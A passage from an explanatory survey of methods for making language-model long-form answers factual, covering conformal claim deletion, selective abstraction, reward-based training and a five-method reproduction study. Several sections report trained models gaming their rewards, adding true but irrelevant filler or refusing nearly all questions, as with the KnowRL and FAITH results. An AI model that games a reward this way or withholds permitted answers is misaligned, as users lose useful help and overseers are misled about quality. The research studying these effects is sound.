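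and α is the error rate the user will accept. For a new text, this gives

P(every surviving claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the lowest safe cut-offs for nine calibration biographies are 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. If α is 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the program uses the eighth-smallest cut-off, 0.80, and deletes every claim that scores 0.80 or less.

A tenth biography also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows it. If the tenth prompt is of the same kind as the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted order. In eight of those places it is below 0.80, so only correct claims survive, which gives the text an 80% chance of being error-free.

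A 90% guarantee would require the ninth cut-off, 0.95. Nine biographies are too few for a 95% guarantee, because k would be 10 and the program would have to delete everything.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random. Poor scores only raise the cut-off, which deletes more correct claims along with the false ones. An empty text counts as correct, so deleting everything always satisfies the guarantee.

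### What deletion removed

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts each from FActScore's biographies, Natural Questions (Google search questions) and a set of mathematics problems. They checked GPT-4's claims by hand. Their best method for scoring claims had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many supported each claim.

| Prompts | Error-free before deletion | Error-free after deletion | Claims deleted |
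|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search questions | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about a tenth |

At the 80% setting, most biographies lost about half their claims. The biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his birth date, birthplace and award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching. The biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera lost all its claims, and GPT-4 wrote only that it was uncertain and that the reader should use a search engine.

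Deletion sometimes left a less specific statement behind. For example, the original text about the voice actor Katsunosuke Hori mentioned anime and video games and then named some of his roles. Deletion removed the named roles but kept the general claim.

Deletion can also damage the surrounding text. The biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar lost the claim that he had polio but still said that he took up sport "despite his condition". SlotSum's output similarly contained "( born )" with no birth details.

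### Limits of the guarantee

The 80% is an average over prompts. If half the prompts are about famous people and half are about obscure ones, the method could meet its target with 95% error-free texts for the first group and 65% for the second. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a version that enforces the guarantee separately for each group. The paper also warns that a rule can meet its target while keeping too few claims to be useful.

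The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has only one. With nine texts per set, the true rate varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so an unlucky developer could easily get 65%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 texts at a time, and their measured rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points. More calibration texts reduce this variation, but people have to check every claim in them.

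The calibration texts must also resemble the texts the system will filter. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the method on GPT-4 claims from Mohri and Hashimoto's study and applied it to text from a small Qwen model. The share of error-free outputs could then fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and the drop was largest in mathematics.

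In another test, replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test texts with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of error-free outputs. Adding enough false claims to the calibration texts brought the share back to the target but left many more outputs empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how many false claims to expect.

### Deletion after retrieval

Chen and colleagues gave the writing model a suitable source, such as the person's Wikipedia page, so they did not test retrieval itself. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied deletion to a working RAG system that searches up to three times, using what it has found to write the next query. They scored each claim c by

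R(c) = the highest value of sim(question, d) × sim(c, d) over all retrieved passages d

where sim is the cosine similarity of two texts' vectors. Negative values count as zero. A claim scores high if some passage resembles both it and the question.

The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. "Answers left" is the share of answers with at least one claim remaining, and "fully supported" is the share of those remaining answers that have no unsupported claims.

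| Target | NQ: claims kept | NQ: answers left | NQ: fully supported | TriviaQA: claims kept | TriviaQA: answers left | TriviaQA: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 46.4% | 74.3% | 69.0% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

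On NQ, the method met its 95% target, with 96.4% of answers free of unsupported claims, but nine-tenths of the answers were empty. The non-empty answers were hardly more reliable than those at the 80% target, and the share of their claims that had support fell from 87.1% to 82.1%. Only about three non-empty answers remained in each test set at the 95% target, so the figures for them are rough.

Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per dataset and used 30 of them for calibration. At a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, which is 30, so the program used the highest of the 30 cut-offs. A single false claim with a high score could then delete most of the answers. A larger calibration set would make the result less dependent on one claim.

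The score is probably also part of the problem, because it measures how closely a passage resembles a claim, not whether the passage supports it. A passage about Monperrus's life would resemble "born in 1978" almost as closely as "born in 1981". Chen and colleagues had better results with entailment models, which are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. In their comparisons on biographies, scores based on the whole source document did at least as well as a language model's stated confidence. The entailment model needed about a thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text. Every kind of score still led to the loss of many correct claims at strict settings.

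### Choosing a whole draft

Another way to avoid damaged text is to have the model write several drafts and accept or reject each one whole. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 20 drafts for each prompt. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each claim was correct, assuming the earlier claims were correct. The program multiplied these estimates and accepted a draft if the product reached a calibrated threshold. Ten claims at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

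The program then picks at random among the accepted drafts and an abstention such as "I don't know who that is". The abstention has a fixed weight β, which was 0.1 in the experiments. If a share q of the drafts passes,

P(abstain) = β / (β + (1 − β)q).

The system abstains 10% of the time even when all 20 drafts pass, 31% when five pass, and always when none pass.

This method gives the same kind of guarantee as deletion. Deletion shortens most biographies, whereas Emmenegger and colleagues' system gives long answers about some people and none about others. The biographies it did write contained substantially more claims than those left after deletion. In GPT-5.4's ratings, they also lost less completeness and helpfulness as the target rose.

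With abstentions included, however, the judge rated the new system's biographies below those produced by deletion. The biographies it did produce were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct. The gain was clearer in mathematics, where removing a step makes a proof incomplete. Deletion left very many proofs incomplete at targets of 60% and above. It does less harm to a biography, which is still useful without a birth date.

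The comparison may also understate what deletion can do. Emmenegger and colleagues deleted whole sentences, so a correct birthplace could be lost because it was in the same sentence as a doubtful date.

### Replacing a claim with a less exact one

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method that rewrites uncertain answers in more general terms instead of discarding them. In tests on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, answers with more cautious wording were correct more often but less specific.

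Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, developed selective abstraction for long texts such as biographies. It works as follows:

1. A model writes the text and splits it into atomic claims.
2. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a threshold θ, it writes a series of less exact versions and rates those too. A date might go from 3 March 1920 to March 1920, 1920, the 1920s and the 20th century.
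4. A program chooses the most exact version with a rating above θ. If no version qualifies, it drops the claim.
5. The model combines the chosen versions into a new text.

Each version should follow logically from the one before it. Goren and colleagues checked 582 of these steps by hand and found that the new version followed in 96.2% of them, and that each version was less specific than the last.

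The sentence "Marc Muniesa, born on 23 June 1989, is a Portuguese professional footballer who has played for Stoke City" combines SlotSum's errors about him. He is Spanish and was born on 27 March 1992. The confidence ratings in the table are invented, and θ is 80.

| Claim | Confidence | Less exact versions | Deletion | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 23 June 1989 | 30 | 1989 (50), 1980s (75), 20th century (99) | Removed | Born in the 20th century |
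| Portuguese | 55 | From the Iberian Peninsula (85) | Removed | From the Iberian Peninsula |
| Professional footballer | 98 | None needed | Kept | Kept |
| Has played for Stoke City | 90 | None needed | Kept | Kept |

Deleting the doubtful claims leaves "Marc Muniesa is a professional footballer who has played for Stoke City". Making them less specific gives "Marc Muniesa, born in the 20th century, is a professional footballer from the Iberian Peninsula who has played for Stoke City". Both are correct. The second contains a little more information, although few readers would learn anything from the century of his birth.

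A less specific claim is true only if its wider range includes the right answer. If θ were 70, abstraction would give "born in the 1980s", which is false because the original date, though less than three years off, was in the wrong decade. Deletion would still give a correct sentence. "Around 1990" would also be true, but abstraction that goes from year to decade to century skips it.

### Risk and retained information

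Goren and colleagues measure errors by risk, which is 1 minus factual precision. A program based on gpt-oss-120b searches Wikipedia to check each claim. Judged against 500 labels assigned by hand, 92.2% of the claims the program marked as supported were correct, and it marked 90.5% of the correct claims as supported.

They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects. If E is the set of all people and E_c the set of people who fit claim c,

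I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|.

Wikidata, a public knowledge base, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. A claim that fits fewer people contains more information, so "born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the original.

This coverage differs from factual recall because the original's false claims also count as information. Replacing a false birthplace with a vague but true one lowers coverage, even though the reader loses nothing of value. The Wikidata counts are also approximate. When an AI agent estimated the same quantities from web searches, its estimates were within 0.05 of the Wikidata ones in only half of 500 cases.

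Raising θ lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarises the trade-off:

AURC = ∫ risk(coverage) d(coverage).

A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of retained information.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on FActScore's 183 biographies and 76 prompts from LongFact. They compared abstraction with seven alternatives:

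- deleting low-confidence claims
- having the model revise its whole answer
- repeating that revision up to four times
- revising each doubtful claim separately, without a series of versions
- telling the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty as it writes
- merging what five sampled answers have in common
- having the model check its answer with verification questions

The table gives the AURC for biographies, multiplied by 100.

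| Model | Deletion | Abstraction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% |

The average reduction was 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact. Abstraction beat the strongest alternative, revising doubtful claims separately, by an average of only 7% to 8%, and did slightly worse than it with gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Most of the gain over deletion therefore comes from rewriting claims instead of removing them, and the ordered series of versions adds a little more.

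The risk measure also somewhat favours abstraction, much as FActScore favours padding, because it counts a vague claim as much as an exact one. Goren and colleagues limit this effect by telling the model to leave trivial statements out of the final text.

### Setting the threshold for abstraction

Goren and colleagues choose θ in a similar way to the deletion method, but they work with claims instead of whole texts. For each claim in the calibration texts, the program finds the lowest θ at which the chosen version is correct. This value is 0 if the original claim is true. For Muniesa's birth date it is 75, because at 75 the program rejects "1980s" and moves on to "20th century". The program then sorts these values and sets θ to the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is now the number of claims.

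As a result, an α of 0.2 means that with deletion one biography in five may contain an error, while with abstraction one claim in five may be wrong. If a biography has 30 claims and errors are independent, an 80% chance that all of them are correct requires an error rate of about 0.7% per claim, so "80%" is a much stricter standard for deletion than for abstraction.

The procedure is designed to keep the true risk within a margin ε of the target α with a chosen probability. It calculates ε from the number of calibration claims, as if the claims were independent. But a model with little information about a person is likely to get many claims about that person wrong, so the real margin is probably wider. In 500 runs on each benchmark, average risk came close to the target. Thresholds calibrated on LongFact also worked reasonably well on biographies, though less well than on LongFact.

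Abstraction is slow because the model has to write and rate several versions of each doubtful claim. In a test on biographies of ten people, the average time for each rose from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b.

### Where the scores come from, and what this means for obscure people

All these methods use outside evidence to label the calibration claims, but most do not use it to score a new text.

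| Study | Source of the score for a new claim | Outside evidence in the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4's stated confidence, or agreement with five more of its answers | No |
| Emmenegger and colleagues | Stated confidence of another model, GPT-4o | No |
| Goren and colleagues | Stated confidence of the model that wrote the text | No |
| Rehman and Yeh | Similarity to retrieved passages | Yes, but it measures resemblance |
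| Chen and colleagues | Entailment by a source, or a model's confidence after reading it | Yes |

A score without outside evidence depends on what a model has learned, and models learn least about obscure people. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt instructed GPT-4 to give the lowest confidence to facts "like the birthdays of non-notable people". This is sensible for a model working from memory, but it also leads to the deletion of birthdays that GPT-4 gets right. Keeping a false claim is worse for the reader, and this happens when a model gives high confidence to a false birth year or repeats it in all five extra answers.

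Goren and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better than two scores based on the model's internal probabilities. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim by gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence ranked the correct claim higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many errors therefore still had high scores. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the claims were initially unsupported. At a θ of 98, the biography had lost 82% of its information, and 17% of the remaining claims were still unsupported.

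Outside evidence helps most with little-known people. On Chen and colleagues' set of 198 such people, the small model Qwen3-4B, given the right Wikipedia page, wrote biographies about as adequate as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. An entailment model can then check each claim against the same page. If no page covers the person, a true claim gets as little support as a false one, and a strict filter deletes both. Selective abstraction could use an entailment score instead of the model's own confidence, and the system could then reduce a claim to what the source supports. Goren and colleagues tested selective abstraction only with scores from the model that wrote the text.

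### True but useless?

One objection to abstraction is that a model can avoid errors by saying nothing of interest. For example, the strictest version of Cukor's biography replaced his date of death with the statement that he "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

Goren and colleagues reply that the user sets the threshold, so nobody has to accept text that vague. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the original or abstracted answer in each of 100 pairs would be more useful to the person asking. It judged each pair three times, without knowing which answer was which. By majority vote, it preferred the abstracted answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human judge agreed with the majority in 25 of 30 pairs.

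The result depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the abstracted answer won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, it won 3 and lost 12. Goren and colleagues suggest that in many of those 12 pairs the two answers were about equally correct, so abstraction had removed detail without removing enough errors to compensate.

The 35.61% improvement in AURC also came from GPT-5.2. The two results are compatible because the improvement is relative to deletion, whereas the judges compared abstraction with the unedited text. For an accurate model, abstraction may be a better edit than deletion, but at these thresholds readers were often better off with the unedited text. Goren and colleagues did not ask the judges to compare abstraction with deletion, so it is unclear whether readers would prefer "born in the 20th century" or no birth date.

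## Training with rewards for precision and detail, and an attempt to reproduce the gains

Deletion and abstraction edit a text after the model has written it, whereas training can change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training uses the score as a reward, making high-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the Chen paper on claim deletion, reported that such training raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported facts by 23%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, then rebuilt this method and four others and found no substantial gain from any of them in a common test. However, they trained Chen's method for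 only about a tenth of the original number of steps.

### From checked claims to a reward

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to reason about a question before answering it. After a first stage of imitating good examples, the training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to the same question.
2. A program based on VeriScore counts the claims in each answer and how many of them Google results support.
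3. A formula turns the counts into a reward.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If the four rewards are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.55, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the last two. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. Running its searches and judgements in parallel cut the time to under five seconds.

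The simplest reward is precision, S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. It favours short answers, because a model that states its surest facts first usually lowers its precision by continuing. An answer with one supported claim scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty claims that are all supported. If the reward also treats an answer with no claims as error-free, the model takes even less risk by refusing to answer.

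Chen and colleagues added terms for detail and relevance:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

J is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. One true claim on its own earns 0.5, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98. Suppose the model adds a claim with probability p of being supported. On the precision term alone, this raises the expected reward when

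(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1).

For a biography with 12 supported claims out of 20, the threshold is 12/21, or 57%. F1@K with a target of 26 facts would set it at 26%, so the precision term discourages guessing much more strongly. At λ = 0.1, the detail term lowers the threshold from 57% to 49%.

A refusal contains no claims, so it earns 0 on the first two reward terms. A model that knows nothing about a person therefore does better by making any claim that might be true, even one that isn't about that person. In an early experiment, the model described Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

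### The published gains

Chen and colleagues tested different combinations of the three terms on six sets of questions, including FActScore's biographies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
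| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline figures come from the fourth row, where λ is 0, so the detail term did not contribute to the 23% increase in supported facts. Even training with the precision term alone led to more facts than the original model produced, perhaps because the term's denominator gives longer answers a small advantage.

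Adding the detail term to the precision term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A score that counts only supported and unsupported claims would rank this version first.

On biographies, the headline model's supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8. Its precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of its claims still lacked support. The researchers used different language models as judges in training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. But both stages relied on the VeriScore method, and no people checked the results.

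They also trained on fixed pairs of answers in which one answer had higher precision than the other. This raised precision almost as much, to 67.8%, and increased supported claims to 25.7, but the win rate dropped to 37.8%.

### Rewarding recall separately

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, gave recall its own reward. Their method, KLCF, has the untrained model answer each question eight times, checks the claims against Wikipedia and makes a checklist of the important supported ones. During training, a program marks each fact on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The rewards are

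recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted).

These cover only facts on the list. For every other claim, a small model trained on supported and refuted claims estimates how likely it is to be true, and the average of these estimates is used as a truthfulness reward. Because the Wikipedia checks happen in advance, training needs no searches. Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with about 11 for FActScore or VeriScore when each ran in parallel.

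The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B under different weights. The last three columns use LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, with a target of 32 facts.

| Weights for recall, precision and truthfulness | FActScore | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 |
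| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but cut recall by almost half. A developer who looked only at FActScore would choose that version. The mixed reward raised precision by nearly 12 points without reducing recall.

KLCF can only improve how a model uses facts it already has. If none of the eight answers mentions Monperrus's birth year, the year won't be on the checklist, and the model won't be penalized for leaving it out. Li and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted the model to express its existing knowledge honestly. They suggest adding retrieval when the model needs new facts.

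### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a simpler reward: 1 if the retrieved evidence supports everything in the answer, and 0 otherwise. To preserve the model's other abilities, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. In theory, the best solution raises the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor. A long error-free biography therefore keeps its original odds against a short one.

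Long biographies are less often error-free, however, so training on this reward will still tend to shorten answers.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward without the KL penalty. A long answer scores 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to 0.2 for formatting faults. The paper's evaluation counts a refusal as correct because it contains no false claims. If the reward does the same, a refusal scores about 0.8, and a detailed answer has a higher expected reward only if it has more than an 80% chance of being entirely correct. Few biographies by a small model would reach that threshold.

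After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FActScore prompts, and a second model, MiMo-7B, refused about 20%. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results on 100 prompts from each benchmark. The last two columns show the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct or incorrect.

| Benchmark | Training | Claims per answer | Correct | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
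| FActScore | Before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FActScore | After | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | Before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | After | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On biographies, where the model knew little, training removed about ten false claims per answer and added one true claim. On LongFact, where the model was already accurate, training removed six true claims and two false ones. A variant that ignored the model's reasoning during training did worse on biographies, with about 2.7 correct claims per answer, so the gain there depends on the details of the method.

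Wang and colleagues tried two ways of restoring detail. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter ones. Rewarding the number of claims directly produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

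The models learned to refuse faster than they learned to answer correctly. On trivia questions, MiMo's wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its correct answers increased mainly afterwards. The refusals depended on the prompt. In one experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model never recognised an unanswerable question.

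### Training a model to label what it is sure of

*Only Say What You Know* describes calibration-aware generation, which separates what a model considers from what it states in its answer. The model first reasons about a question, and VeriScore measures the share of claims in each step that are supported. Steps above a cut-off are labelled "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. The model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer, so it can later label its own steps and write the final answer by itself, without searching.

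In a sample of 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained only information from the original reasoning and answer.

The cut-off works like the confidence threshold in a points system where saying nothing scores 0. Cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in the experiments, which corresponds to awarding 1 point for a correct statement and deducting between two-thirds of a point and 1 point for an error.

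The same study also trained models with the reward from Chen and colleagues and with the binary reward. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| Refusing whole questions | 26.7% | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Reward from Chen and colleagues | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
| Binary reward | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1% |
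| Calibration-aware generation | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8% |

Both rewards increased recall by about 13 points but barely changed precision, even though Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 23.1 points for the same underlying model. The comparison isn't exact because the starting model here had already learned to reason from examples, and the training questions and judge were different.

Calibration-aware generation improved both precision and recall for Llama. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, but recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Qwen3-8B's answers also became 63% shorter, which suggests that the earlier answers contained a lot of repetition or unsupported material.

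Retrieval helped much more than any of this training. Without retrieval, calibration-aware generation raised Llama's F1 on biographies from 48.2% to 61.1%. Retrieval alone raised it to 81.3%, and combining the two raised it to 88.3%. Training therefore still helped when the model had sources, but it added 7.0 points rather than the 12.9 it added without them.

### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya and colleagues began by repeating each method in its original setting, as far as the published code and data allowed. They call the method from Chen and colleagues FactGRPO. The other four work as follows:

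- FLAME ranks several answers to a factual question by precision and trains the model to prefer the better one.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average.
- KnowRL rewards short answers with 2 points if they are right, −1 if they are wrong and 1 for a refusal. It also checks facts in the model's reasoning.
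- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes this estimate into the prompt and gives a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on it.

The measures in the next table differ between methods, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
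| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA score | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its final stage | Change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced completely. FLAME again gave more accurate biographies than standard training, but by 2.6 points rather than the original 5.6, and its answers were less helpful. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, with more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. The retrained version failed to improve on the starting point, probably because Amatya and colleagues left out the general conversation data included in the original training. The original study had also found a small loss without those data.

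KnowRL's score rose despite a large loss of recall because the score leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2% before training. It answered two questions correctly, or 5.7% of the 35 it attempted, compared with nine correct answers before training.

Its reward helps to explain this. If an answer has probability p of being right, attempting it has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, while refusing earns 1. Attempting is therefore better only if p exceeds two-thirds, and a small model's chance of answering one of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly is rarely close to that. In four training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model learned to refuse 97% to 100% of the time. A fifth run used the same reward but combined an initial stage of imitation with a lower learning rate, and its model refused only 0.2% of the time, so whether the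 model learned to refuse also depended on the rest of the training.

### The common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues next trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with the original model. Their main tests included 495 biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. The table covers the 490 biographies that they could score for every method. They measured recall against a target of 20 facts. The last two columns count only supported claims that a language model also judged relevant to the request.

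| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | Precision, relevant only | F1, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.468 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
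| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH reached the highest precision, 0.374, by writing almost nothing. Its average biography contained 0.4 supported claims, and its recall was 0.019. Training the model to imitate the short reference answers in question-answering datasets had cut its average biography from 274 words to 3, and the later reward stage did not change the length.

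FactGRPO's F1 of 0.342 was significantly higher than the original model's 0.325, but the gain was small, and it was no longer significant when the target number of facts was set to 23.

On short questions, no method was significantly more accurate than the original model. FLAME raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only by declining more questions, and accuracy over all the questions stayed at about 3%. FAITH and FactGRPO lost about 25 and 18 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

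The type of training mattered little. Methods that score new answers during training did no better than those that use fixed examples. For the methods with their own imitation stage, most of the change had happened by the end of that stage, and the next stage changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points.

### True claims about something else

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are true but irrelevant to the request. When they prompted a FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the output was a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, about the same as an answer with 13 claims, all true. Another answer, to a prompt about Rangi Te Kanawa, described the life of the singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

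These examples come from a model trained without the relevance term, but adding it made no measurable difference in their experiments. The relevance term can add at most 0.1 to the reward, while the precision term can add almost 1. A model that has no information about Suarez would therefore get a much higher reward for stating general facts about gardening than for refusing to answer.

This shows that the training objective rewards filler, but training does not appear to have increased filler in the biographies. The original model averaged 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and FactGRPO averaged 1.1. On the other factual requests, the number rose only from 4.0 to 4.4. Chen and colleagues trained for much longer, so the falling win rates they reported are better evidence that a model can learn to add filler.

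*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that would give less credit for filler. Each question has a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover. Recall is the weighted share of those points in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's parts that are both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. It would give almost no credit for the facts about garden designers, because a biography of Suarez does not need them.

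### An audit of the scores

The choice of scoring method affected the results more than the choice of training method did. Amatya and colleagues measured several of these effects.

For every method that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other requests. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the original model. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web results had supported. With this change, FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

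The target number of facts, K, had a large effect on F1. For biographies, median claim counts ranged from 5 to 29, depending on the group of models. As K increased over that range, the original model's F1 fell from 0.442 to 0.331 for the same texts.

The way empty answers were scored affected FAITH the most. An answer with no claims counted as zero precision, so FAITH's precision on the non-biography requests was 10.1%, the lowest of any method. Leaving out the empty answers would have raised it to 78.1%.

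When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the verdicts.

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the verdicts about support, and where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. VeriScore mostly erred by rejecting supported claims. Of the claims it accepted, 97% were supported, but so were 35% of those it rejected. The real precision of all these models is therefore probably higher than the tables show. Applying these rates to the original model raises its estimated precision from 35.1% to roughly 57%, although the sample was not designed for such an estimate.

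The relevance labels were also too strict. The researchers agreed with 99% of the judge's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits, and there is probably less filler than they suggest.

### How much the reproduction can rule out

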